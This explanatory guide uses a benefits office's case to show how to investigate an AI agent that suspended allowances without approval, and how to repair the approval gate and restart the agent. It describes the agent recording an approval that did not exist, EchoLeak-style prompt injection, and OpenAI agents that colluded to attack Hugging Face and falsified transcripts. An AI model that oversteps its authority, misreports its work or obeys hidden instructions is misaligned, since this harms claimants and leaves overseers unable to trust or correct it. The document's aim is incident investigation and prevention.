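By Tuesday evening, the benefits office has paused its agent and restored the three allowances, but it does not know why the payment system suspended them without approval. The duty officer's first record lists three guesses. The investigators have to test these, consider other causes, and find out whether October's nine unapproved suspensions had the same cause. The governance team leads the investigation because the payments team chose the settings that may have failed.

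### Building the timeline

The investigators first list what each system recorded in chronological order, leaving out explanations. They start well before 09:42, because the decisive entry may be an old change to a setting. They also note which system wrote each entry.

The timeline for an agent has to cover many steps, whereas a single input and output might be enough for an older AI system. Pustozerova and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that organisations report an agent incident as a trajectory, the whole sequence of reasoning steps, tool uses, memory accesses and messages that led to it. The proposal concerns security incidents, but its description of the agent could also be used when the agent itself caused the event.

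The proposal distinguishes theoretical autonomy, which the design allows, from effective autonomy, which the agent had during the incident. The benefits agent was designed so that it could not suspend an allowance without a caseworker's approval. On Tuesday it suspended three allowances with no human decision. An investigator who described only the design would wrongly report that a person approves every suspension.

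Pustozerova and colleagues also want the report to include the agent's context, which is all the text available to the model at each step. Some of it may exist only during the run, so they recommend storing it in full where nobody can tamper with it. They leave open how long before and after an incident the logs need to reach. The duty officer's copy of the agent's session lets the investigators include it in the timeline for request 3051:

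| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:41:20 | Agent's session | The agent asks the approval service about request 3051. No answer comes back. |
| 09:41:31 | Payment system | A command to suspend arrives under request 3051, with the agent's credential. |
| 09:41:31 | Payment system | Query to the approval service: is 3051 approved? |
| 09:41:46 | Approval service | Error: database time-out. Query on 3051 unanswered. |
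| 09:42:01 | Payment system | No reply after 30 seconds. Time-out rule: allow. |
| 09:42:01 | Payment system | Allowance suspended. Approval checked: blank. |
| 09:42:03 | Agent's notes | "Approved, suspension applied." |

The entries for the other two requests follow the same pattern.

### Testing rival explanations

An explanation is useful if it predicts a log entry that the other explanations do not. The investigators should write these predictions down before they read the logs, because almost any log can seem to fit the explanation they already favour. They add a fourth explanation to the duty officer's three: a permission error, in which the agent's credential let it suspend payments without going through the gate.

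| Explanation | What the records should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system treated a missing reply as approval | A query, no reply, and a rule that lets the action through | All of these, for each suspension |
| Somebody switched on automatic approval | A change to the settings, and approvals with no person behind them | No change and no approvals |
| A caseworker approved and the service lost the entries | The requests on a caseworker's screen before 09:42 | No screen displayed them |
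| Permission error | A suspension without a query, or a permission that avoids the query | A query for every suspension, and no such permission |

The permission error needs the most care because it could also leave a valid credential and a blank approval field. Three pieces of evidence rule it out. The payment system queried the approval service before each suspension, so the commands went through the approval check. The permissions list the administrator exported on Tuesday shows no other way for the agent to suspend a payment. On Monday at 14:05, the agent had used the same credential to send a command for request 3019, whose approval had lapsed. That time the approval service responded, and the payment system refused the command.

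The investigators then test the leading explanation. They copy the payment system's software and Tuesday's settings into a test environment with invented claimants, and send the copy ten commands for requests that nobody has approved. With the approval service running, the copy refuses all ten. With the service disconnected, it carries out all ten after 30 seconds. When they leave the service disconnected but change the time-out rule to "refuse", it carries out none. Since they changed one thing at a time, the only plausible reason for the difference is the original rule, which treated a time-out as approval.

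### Looking for earlier cases

The time-out rule has been in place since the agent went into service at the start of October the year before, so the investigators search back to that day. They look for every suspension without a valid approval and sort the results by cause afterwards, because searching only for time-outs would miss any caused by other faults.

In the 12 months before this October, the payment system carried out 28,000 suspensions. The search finds that 41 of them had no valid approval. Including October's nine, the total is 50 out of 30,400 suspensions, or about one in 608. This total excludes Tuesday's three, which ran in November.

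All nine October suspensions and 36 of the 41 earlier ones ran during a logged time-out. The other five date from the first weeks of service. Their approval fields are also blank, but the approval service keeps its error log for only 12 months, so the office can no longer confirm a time-out. A search of the error log alone would have missed these five.

The rate also rose, from 0.146% in the earlier months to 0.375% in October. October had nine cases, and the earlier rate would have produced three or four. Time-outs cluster, so chance could account for some of the difference. But the office had moved the approval service to new servers on 1 October, and time-outs became more frequent that month. The investigators should run the same search on every other action that depends on the approval service, since the rule may cover those too.

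### What the agent contributed

The time-out rule explains why the payment system accepted the commands but not why the agent sent them without an approval. Ezell and colleagues provide a framework for this second part. They adapt methods for studying human error and sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds, each of which investigators can test with particular records:

| Kind of cause | What it includes | Records that help most |
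|---|---|---|
| System factors, which stay the same from task to task | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | Standing instructions, logs of the connecting code, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors, which belong to the situation | Unclear or conflicting tasks, tools that are unavailable or too powerful, false or malicious information | User's prompts, material the agent retrieved, the tools' versions, state and errors |
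| Cognitive errors, which appear in the agent's behaviour | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out an action properly | Reasoning traces, outputs and actions, with their times |

An incident can have three kinds of cause: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Each needs a different repair. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause, but system and contextual factors lead to them. The word "cognitive" does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. Outputs, times and reasoning traces (the text a model produces while it works towards an answer or action) help investigators identify all three.

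Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need the activity logs and reasoning traces to determine which happened, because the public advisories do not include enough information. Better detection of malicious text would be an appropriate fix only for the first failure.

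The benefits agent's session on Tuesday contained a factor of each kind. The approval service did not respond, which is a contextual factor. The agent recorded an approval it had no evidence for, which is a failure of understanding. Its standing instructions required it to wait for approval but did not cover what to do if the service did not respond, which is a system factor.

The investigators test whether the missing answer from the approval service mattered by rerunning the saved session in a copy connected to dummy systems. When the service gives no answer, the agent sends the command in 13 of 20 runs. When the service returns "waiting" instead, the agent doesn't send the command in any of 20 runs. The missing answer therefore made a difference, but 20 runs give only a rough estimate of how often the agent sends the command without an answer, from about 43% to 82% of the time.

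This framework is less helpful for the time-out rule, which would count at most as a tool that did not work as intended. The rule would have let through a premature command from any program. The investigators have to look at the office as well as the agent to explain why nobody had noticed it in 13 months.

### Asking why instead of who

To establish what happened, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST). They consider analysing components one by one insufficient, because security risks in agent systems often emerge from interactions between components. In their example, an error occurs when several agents jointly approve payments or update records. Each agent had a narrow task and the logs are fragmented, so it is hard to determine which component or design choice was responsible.

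CAST comes from the study of accidents. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of teaching slides, works through the crash of Comair flight 5191 at Lexington in 2006. The crew took off from runway 26, which was too short for the aircraft, instead of runway 22. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. If investigators ask who made the mistake, they find two pilots who did not check their compass heading against the runway, and the inquiry can end there.

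Investigators who use CAST ask why the pilots' actions made sense to them. Construction had changed the taxi route, but the crew's chart did not show the change, and they never received the local notice about it. The only controller on duty was short of sleep and handling both tower and radar. Official guidance called for two controllers, but managers had given it only verbally, and staff at the facility believed it was only a preference. The airport had passed its last three inspections and assumed that compliance meant safety. Replacing the pilots would not have changed any of these conditions.

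The slides warn against hindsight and against believing that every accident has a single root cause. Organisations that believe this tend to fix one symptom after another and have the same accident again. Investigators therefore record what each person or body involved was responsible for, what it did, what it believed, and the circumstances in which it made its decisions.

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) divides the method into five steps. Investigators assemble the facts, including the loss and the safety rule that should have prevented it. They draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what feedback comes back. They examine each part's role in the loss, look for flaws in the structure as a whole, and recommend improvements.

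Walsh and Schulker give the example of a health system that used a model to choose patients for extra care. Developers had trained the model to predict future costs as a stand-in for medical need, and it underestimated the needs of Black patients. The system enrolled the highest-scoring patients automatically and referred others to doctors. Walsh and Schulker found that the doctors trusted the model and had similar biases, so their review did not remove the risk. Doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback on how the model performed in use.

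The benefits office can analyse its own case in the same way:

| Who | What they did | Why it made sense at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer of the payment system | Set the system to treat a time-out as approval | The same rule covered outgoing allowances, where a block could have left tenants without rent money |
| Testers | Passed the gate | The test plan covered "approve" and "reject" but not a missing answer |
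| IT operations | Treated time-outs as a minor performance problem | Nobody had told them that a time-out could stop an allowance |
| Caseworker | Approved six suspensions that had already run | She may have had no other way to clear the queue, and no rule required a report |
| Head of payments | Kept the agent running | Until November, nobody gave her a comparison of suspensions and approvals |

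An inquiry into who made the mistake would probably stop at the programmer or the caseworker. The table shows that some people could see the time-outs and others could see the suspensions, but neither group knew about both.

CAST's main drawback is the work it takes. Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, found that in-depth incident analyses in healthcare often focus on errors by frontline staff, but that a lack of time and knowledge limits the use of CAST there. The benefits office would do best to reserve the full method for events with a high grade. For the rest, it can ask why each action made sense and what feedback was missing, which takes an hour or two.

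### Missing evidence and investigators with a stake

The office has the record of the agent's session for Tuesday's three suspensions but not for the 50 earlier ones, because it kept no copies and the vendor has deleted its copies. The office can therefore show that the gate failed in the earlier cases, but not why the agent sent each command. Running the agent again helps only partly. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools and data as they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed in testing. Even if the agent had behaved correctly in all 20 repeat runs, that would have been weak evidence about what happened on Tuesday.

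A reasoning trace is better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards, because the model wrote the trace before acting. But Ezell and colleagues caution that a trace does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. The investigators should treat the stated reason as another hypothesis to test, as they did when they changed the missing answer to "waiting".

Investigators who built the system know where the logs are and what each entry means, but they may share the assumption that caused the failure or have reason to protect their own work. Outside investigators lack that knowledge and depend on the builders for access.

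After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI invited in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 in free use of its models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

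OpenAI decided which dates and questions were in scope. It excluded its own investigation and planned repairs, and it could redact non-public information. The researchers report that no unexplained redaction mattered to their conclusions. They also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement during drafting and editing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own 37-page report contains the full account, from before the attack to the days after it. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

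The researchers' evidence had gaps as well. The data left out a small part of the activity, and some event times were reconstructed. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Until their third visit, the researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a project phase, but it was an agent's name. They went back because OpenAI offered them broader data after they pointed out what was missing. If they had made only a single two-day visit, the error about "PHASEONE" would have stayed in the report.

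Given this case, the benefits office should have an auditor from outside the payments team set the scope and choose the logs, while the programmers explain them. The final report should state who chose the evidence and what the investigators could not see. If the office uses an AI system to read its logs, a person should check each entry that a finding depends on.

Independent investigations also take time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry into an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, while a narrower first one could establish the basic facts sooner. Virginia's template allows five business days for the whole investigation. The office could report on the approval gate within that time and continue to study the agent afterwards.

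### What published reports leave out

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 reports of incidents in which agents went beyond their approved limits, published between January 2025 and September 2026. Only one of the incidents happened in ordinary deployment. The rest came from evaluations, training and internal tests. The reports often omit facts that an investigator would need:

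- **Whether the agent could have finished its task within its limits.** Nine reports leave this unknown. In six others the task was impossible, which several developers identify as part of the cause.
- **Whether the agent could stop.** Five reports do not mention stopping, and only one indicates whether the agent had a way to do so. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a wrong setting defeated the command. It tried to give up seven more times.
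- **How many attempts failed.** The reports give neither the number of attempts before the one that succeeded nor the number that a barrier blocked.
- **When somebody noticed.** Most reports on evaluations give no detection date.

One person did the original coding. A second person, working independently, agreed on whether the task was possible in only 55% of cases, mostly because the reports were so unclear that one reader inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the disagreement supports the finding that reports leave out whether the task was possible.

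The blocked attempts matter because how often an agent oversteps and how often a barrier fails to stop it are separate quantities. Suppose the payment system's log records that, over the same 13 months, it refused 200 of the agent's suspension commands for lack of a valid approval. With the 50 that succeeded, the agent sent 250 commands without valid approval, and the system blocked 80% of them. If the office counted only the 50, it could not tell whether the agent rarely overstepped and the barrier was weak, or the agent often overstepped and the barrier was strong.

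### Writing findings with a level of confidence

Bouke grades the source behind each answer as high, medium or low, and distinguishes interpretations from figures that follow from the published numbers. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's numbers that tasks no model had solved were 47 times as likely as other tasks to come up on the agents' message board. OpenAI wrote that the models rarely gave up. Bouke takes this to mean that they almost never stopped safely, but labels this reading an interpretation because OpenAI published no measured rate.

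The benefits office can rate its confidence in each finding as high, moderate or low. High means that independent records agree and the investigators have ruled out the rival explanations. Moderate means that the evidence fits but an important record is missing or a rival explanation remains. Low means that the finding is plausible but nobody has tested it.

| Finding | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
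| On Tuesday, the payment system treated three unanswered queries as approvals | High | Logs of two systems, and the test with the service disconnected |
| A permission error did not cause these suspensions | High | Queries before all three, the exported permissions, and Monday's refusal |
| The same fault let through October's nine suspensions and 36 earlier ones | High | A logged time-out for each |
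| The same fault let through the other five | Moderate | Blank approval fields, but no error log |
| The agent sent Tuesday's commands because it took a missing answer for approval | Moderate | The session and the repeat runs, which cannot recreate Tuesday exactly |
| The move to new servers caused October's higher rate | Low | The timing fits |

The investigators give each finding its own confidence level, because a single level for the whole investigation would make the explanation for October look as well supported as the one for Tuesday. They also state what evidence would change their assessment. For example, a backup of the old error log could raise confidence in the finding on the five early cases to high, or overturn that finding.

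Open questions belong in the same document. Wijk and colleagues write that they do not know why so many agents' runs ended early on 12 July. The benefits office should likewise record that it does not know why the agent sent the 50 earlier commands, so that nobody later assumes Tuesday's explanation covers them all.

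## Correcting the decisions, repairing the gate and restarting

Changing the time-out rule, which treated a missing answer as an approval, takes an hour, but it won't restore allowances that have already stopped. The benefits office should start with the 50 earlier suspensions and Tuesday's three, because some of the earlier ones may still be in force.

### Why a later signature may not cure the decision

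Under the office's statute, an allowance stops only if somebody with the delegated power decides to stop it. If the system suspends an allowance at nine and a caseworker approves the suspension at eleven, her decision may well be valid, but only from eleven. Some schemes allow backdated decisions, so the legal adviser has to check the statute. If it doesn't allow them, the office had no authority to withhold the allowance between nine and eleven.

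By then she is also deciding whether to undo a suspension, and leaving it in place is less work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions describes discretion as judging how much weight each circumstance deserves, so she has not exercised it if she only confirms that the income was over the limit. In an article on UK recruitment, the legal publisher Chambers describes a similar test for human involvement, which is that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. Even a careful approval fails that test if it is given afterwards.

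Parliament can authorise a computer to make decisions. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel explains that such a law typically treats the system's decision as the decision of a named office-holder, such as the head of a department. Such a provision would establish who suspended the allowance, but not whether anyone considered the circumstances. Australian social security law had a provision of this kind, but the automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments were still unlawful.

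### Reversing, deciding afresh or leaving in place

The Ombudsman's guide tells agencies to plan for large-scale errors before an automated system goes into service. Its options range from suspending the decisions, to remaking them one by one, to large-scale waivers. In the first report on the job seekers' case, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended a plan that could supplement case-by-case review with large-scale remedies, which might be simpler and faster for everybody.

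If the office reverses every suspension, it pays what it withheld up to the date of the first valid decision. This is quick, and claimants do not have to do anything. However, the office also pays some people whose income was over the limit, and it needs a legal power to do that.

If the agency decides each case afresh, a caseworker who took no part in the original decision considers the circumstances and records her reasons. This fits the statute better but takes longer. For an old case, she needs the income limit and rules that applied at the time, so the guide recommends that systems keep earlier versions of their rules.

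The office should leave a suspension in place only if somebody has since made a valid decision and the claimant lost nothing in the meantime.

DEWR reviewed its unlawful cancellations individually because the compensation scheme requires individual consideration of actual loss. It asked what officials would have decided if they had used the discretion lawfully, and compensated only people who would have kept their payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that even if a payment could have been cancelled lawfully, it had still been cancelled unlawfully, which had left people short of money for basic necessities. By December 2025, DEWR had recommended A$936,124.80 in compensation for 651 of the 964 people. Paying the other 313 the same average amount would have cost about A$450,000 more. DEWR avoided that cost but had to pay for the reviews. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's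 report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it, including one to help people describe their losses before it decides on compensation.

The benefits office could use a different remedy for each group:

| Suspensions | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| October's missed payment | Pay the allowance and any resulting costs, such as a late fee | The income was within the limit |
| October's two lifted after a phone call | Correct the file and confirm this in writing | No money was lost, but the file still shows a suspension |
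| October's six approved late | A second caseworker decides each afresh before the next payment file, or the office restores the allowance | Nobody knows whether the first caseworker weighed the circumstances |
| Tuesday's three | Decide afresh while the allowance continues | A caseworker has already restored the payments |
| The 41 earlier ones | Reverse them all, then decide afresh about future payments | The cases are up to 13 months old, and the claimants should not have to reconstruct them |

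Reversing all 41 decisions will seem unfair to some people, because a claimant who was over the limit may receive money that others in the same position did not. The sum is small enough for the office to accept this. If there were 4,000 cases, the office might reverse every decision below a set amount and decide the rest again.

Each letter should identify the suspension and give its date, the amount due and how the office calculated that amount. DEWR's first letters omitted the cancellation date, and its final letters omitted the amount. The letter should also tell the claimant whether she can appeal against the new decision. OPC asks departments to settle that question when they draft a law that lets an official replace a system's decision.

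### Which repairs would have stopped the 50 suspensions

| Repair | Would it have stopped them? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing the gate outside the model | Not by itself, because the payment system already ran the check | The check can contain a faulty rule |
| Failing closed | Yes, if all 50 ran during time-outs | An outage delays valid suspensions |
| Removing the agent's right to suspend | Yes | The approval service gains a powerful credential that needs protection |
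| Short-lived credentials | Yes, if only an approval can create one | Staff may keep a permanent one for emergencies |
| Fewer but better approvals | No, because no caseworker saw the requests in time | The office has to justify each approval it drops |

Enforcement outside the model helps most where the gate is only an instruction. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that records what an agent does and traces where its files came from. When they used the monitor as a gate, the rate at which one agent carried out unsafe actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor can return "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and in its strict setting the gate blocks both "violation" and "unknown". The benefits office's payment system had no equivalent of "unknown", so it treated the lack of a response as approval.

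Failing closed could also stop outgoing allowances, because the same time-out rule covers them. A better rule for an outage is to change nothing. The payment system then keeps paying allowances already approved and starts no suspensions. New awards would have to wait, so the office needs a trained caseworker who can decide urgent ones by hand.

The most thorough repair takes the suspension command away from the agent. Bilal and colleagues distinguish the ability to propose a change from the ability to carry it out. In the benefits office, the agent would still prepare the request, but the approval service would send the command when the caseworker clicked to approve it. A premature command from the agent would then fail whether or not the approval service was running. The office must close other routes too, such as moving a claim to "under review". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of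 how software practitioners handle permissions, notes that agents by design look for another path after somebody refuses a request.

If the old payment system cannot take commands from the approval service, short-lived credentials are the next best choice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "just-in-time" credentials for high-impact actions, which a system issues only when an agent needs them. Each approval could create a credential that works for one claimant and one payment and expires after ten minutes.

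The office should change the time-out rule at once and then remove the agent's permission to suspend payments. Either change alone would probably have prevented all 50 suspensions, but with both in place, a mistake in one will not stop anyone's rent money.

### Why adding approvals can weaken review

After a failure like this, a manager may want to add a second signature on suspensions and new approvals for letters and changes of address, but without more staff, these leave reviewers less time for each request. Suppose a caseworker spends five minutes on each of forty requests a day. If the number of requests triples and her total review time stays the same, she has 100 seconds for each. The suspensions, which need her attention most, are now mixed in with eighty routine requests that she nearly always approves.

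Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not tell them enough to judge the action. Some of those users faced hundreds of prompts in a session. The sample includes only failures, so it does not show how often automatic approval leads to trouble.

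Reducing the number of prompts is not enough either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve every action let through about 40% of the seven. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but let through about 60%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and most of the excessive actions that ran did so because people approved them when prompted.

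That result counts against a simple fatigue theory, since the group with the most prompts did best. But 18 actions in one session are very different from forty a day for a year, and none of these studies followed caseworkers over months. Yan also compared whole designs, so the number of prompts may not explain the gap. The case for fewer approvals in a benefits office rests mainly on the time available and on what practitioners report.

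The evidence on what reviewers see is more direct. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 960 requests, half of them unsafe, on four versions of an approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
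| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more information. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is less certain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points, with a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they had reason to expect some. Caseworkers who rarely see an unsafe request may do worse.

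For a suspension, the screen could read, "This stops Friday's allowance for a household with two children. The employer's correction is still pending." The caseworker should be able to open the evidence behind each statement. She should also have to record her reasons, as the Ombudsman's guide recommends for discretionary decisions. To make time for this, the office can stop requiring approval for actions that do little harm and are easy to undo, as the Government of Canada allows. In its guide, the government also asks departments to plan for reviewers' fatigue and budget for oversight.

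The office can measure the effect itself. With the staff's knowledge, the governance team could add twenty invented requests with known errors to the queue each month, set up so that they can never trigger a real payment. If caseworkers catch eighteen in one month and only eleven after the office adds a new approval, the new approval is probably doing more harm than good.

### Who decides on a restart

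The head of the office should decide, in writing. The head of payments can make the case for a restart, but her own targets suffer while the agent is off. The governance team runs the tests, and the decision should wait until all of these conditions hold:

- Every affected claimant has received a remedy or a date for one.
- The legal adviser has compared each gate with the current statute and delegations.
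- The repaired gate has passed a test for every known way of getting round it.
- Reconciliation runs before each payment file goes to the bank.
- Enough caseworkers are available to review requests, and to suspend payments by hand if the agent stops again.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman set a similar standard for DEWR. The department's secretary was not to resume cancellations until satisfied that the errors were fixed and that policies, processes and systems would keep cancellations lawful. The staffing condition can be the most expensive to meet, since it accounts for most of the A$44 million that The Point reported for the Australian repair.

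US federal agencies face a firmer rule, because M-25-21 requires them to safely stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices. The Executive Office of the President gave them until April 2026 to document those practices. A single failure does not trigger the rule, which depends on whether the practices are in place. But the practices include suitable human oversight, and an agency would struggle to show that its oversight is suitable if the approval gate opens whenever a server is slow. The agency must also stop the system safely, since switching off a benefits system without a manual replacement may leave people unpaid.

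The memorandum has two exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt out where possible. An agency should not relabel a restart as a pilot to avoid the rule, especially if the system has already run for 13 months on claimants who could not opt out.

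### How many clean trials are enough

A run of 500 suspensions without a failure is only weak evidence that the repair worked. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean suspensions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians use as the 95% upper bound on the rate. After 500 clean suspensions the bound is 0.6%, well above the old rate of 50 in 30,400, or 0.16%. The old gate would have had a 44% chance of passing the same test.

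| Clean suspensions | 95% upper bound | Time at 2,400 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | About a week |
| 1,820 | 0.16%, the old rate | Just over three weeks |
| 18,200 | 0.016%, a tenth of the old rate | Seven and a half months |

So the office needs about 1,820 clean suspensions just to show that the gate has improved. If one fails, it needs about 2,880 in total. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but time-outs come in clusters. If the approval service happens to run smoothly for three weeks, 1,820 clean suspensions are weak evidence of how the gate will perform in the next outage.

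Forcing the time-outs is much faster. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend chaos testing, in which testers break parts of a system on purpose. The office disconnects the approval service in the test environment and sends 300 suspension commands that nobody has approved. At 30 seconds each, this takes two and a half hours. If the payment system refuses all 300, the upper bound on its failure rate during a time-out is 1%. The unrepaired copy let through all ten of the commands it was tested on.

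In the past, about one suspension in 608 came from an unapproved command that hit a time-out. If such commands keep arriving at that rate and at most 1% get through, the known cause would produce no more than about one unapproved suspension in 60,800. Showing this through ordinary use would take about 182,000 suspensions without an unapproved one, or more than six years.

The 300 tests should differ from one another, because software that blocks one command will usually block an identical one. Testers can delay the reply by 29 seconds, send a garbled reply, return the answer to another request or restart the service halfway through. The results apply only to the cause being tested. An expired approval, a rejected request, an approval already used once and a move to "under review" each need their own forced test. Software tests also cannot detect whether the law has changed since the rules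 were written.

Ordinary use after the restart is therefore still needed to check for causes nobody thought of. The office can do this safely by holding each suspension until reconciliation has matched it to an approval. A failure would then count in the statistics without a claimant losing her rent money.

### Restarting with less authority, or retiring the agent

Bilal and colleagues define each level of autonomy by what an agent may read, what it may change and which gates it cannot bypass. In their survey, the evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose, and much weaker for agents that make changes. A restart can follow the same order, from reading to making changes. For the first month, the agent compares wages and drafts requests, and caseworkers enter the suspensions themselves. In the second month, the approval service carries out approved suspensions for one team,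 up to twenty a day. The other teams follow once the office has its 1,820 clean suspensions.

The office should also decide beforehand what would return the agent to the previous stage. One unapproved suspension is a reasonable trigger, as is a month in which caseworkers catch fewer than fifteen of the twenty invented requests. If managers set these limits only after a bad month, the backlog will influence their choice.

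Retiring the agent is the better choice if the payment system cannot enforce a gate, if the vendor will not supply its logs, or if a second unknown cause appears after the restart. The same is true if proper review takes about as long as doing the work by hand. If a caseworker needs eight minutes to prepare and decide a suspension herself, and seven to review the agent's request properly, the agent saves one minute per case. At 110 cases a day, that is less than two hours, which the daily checks and monthly tests could easily use up.

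The office may not have to retire the whole system. Comparing wage records causes little harm by itself, and after the repair the agent no longer needs the right to suspend anything. If the office does retire the agent, under the Government of Canada's guide it should remove the agent's access, archive the required records and write down the lessons. Removing access means cancelling every credential the agent held, including any that staff created for tests.
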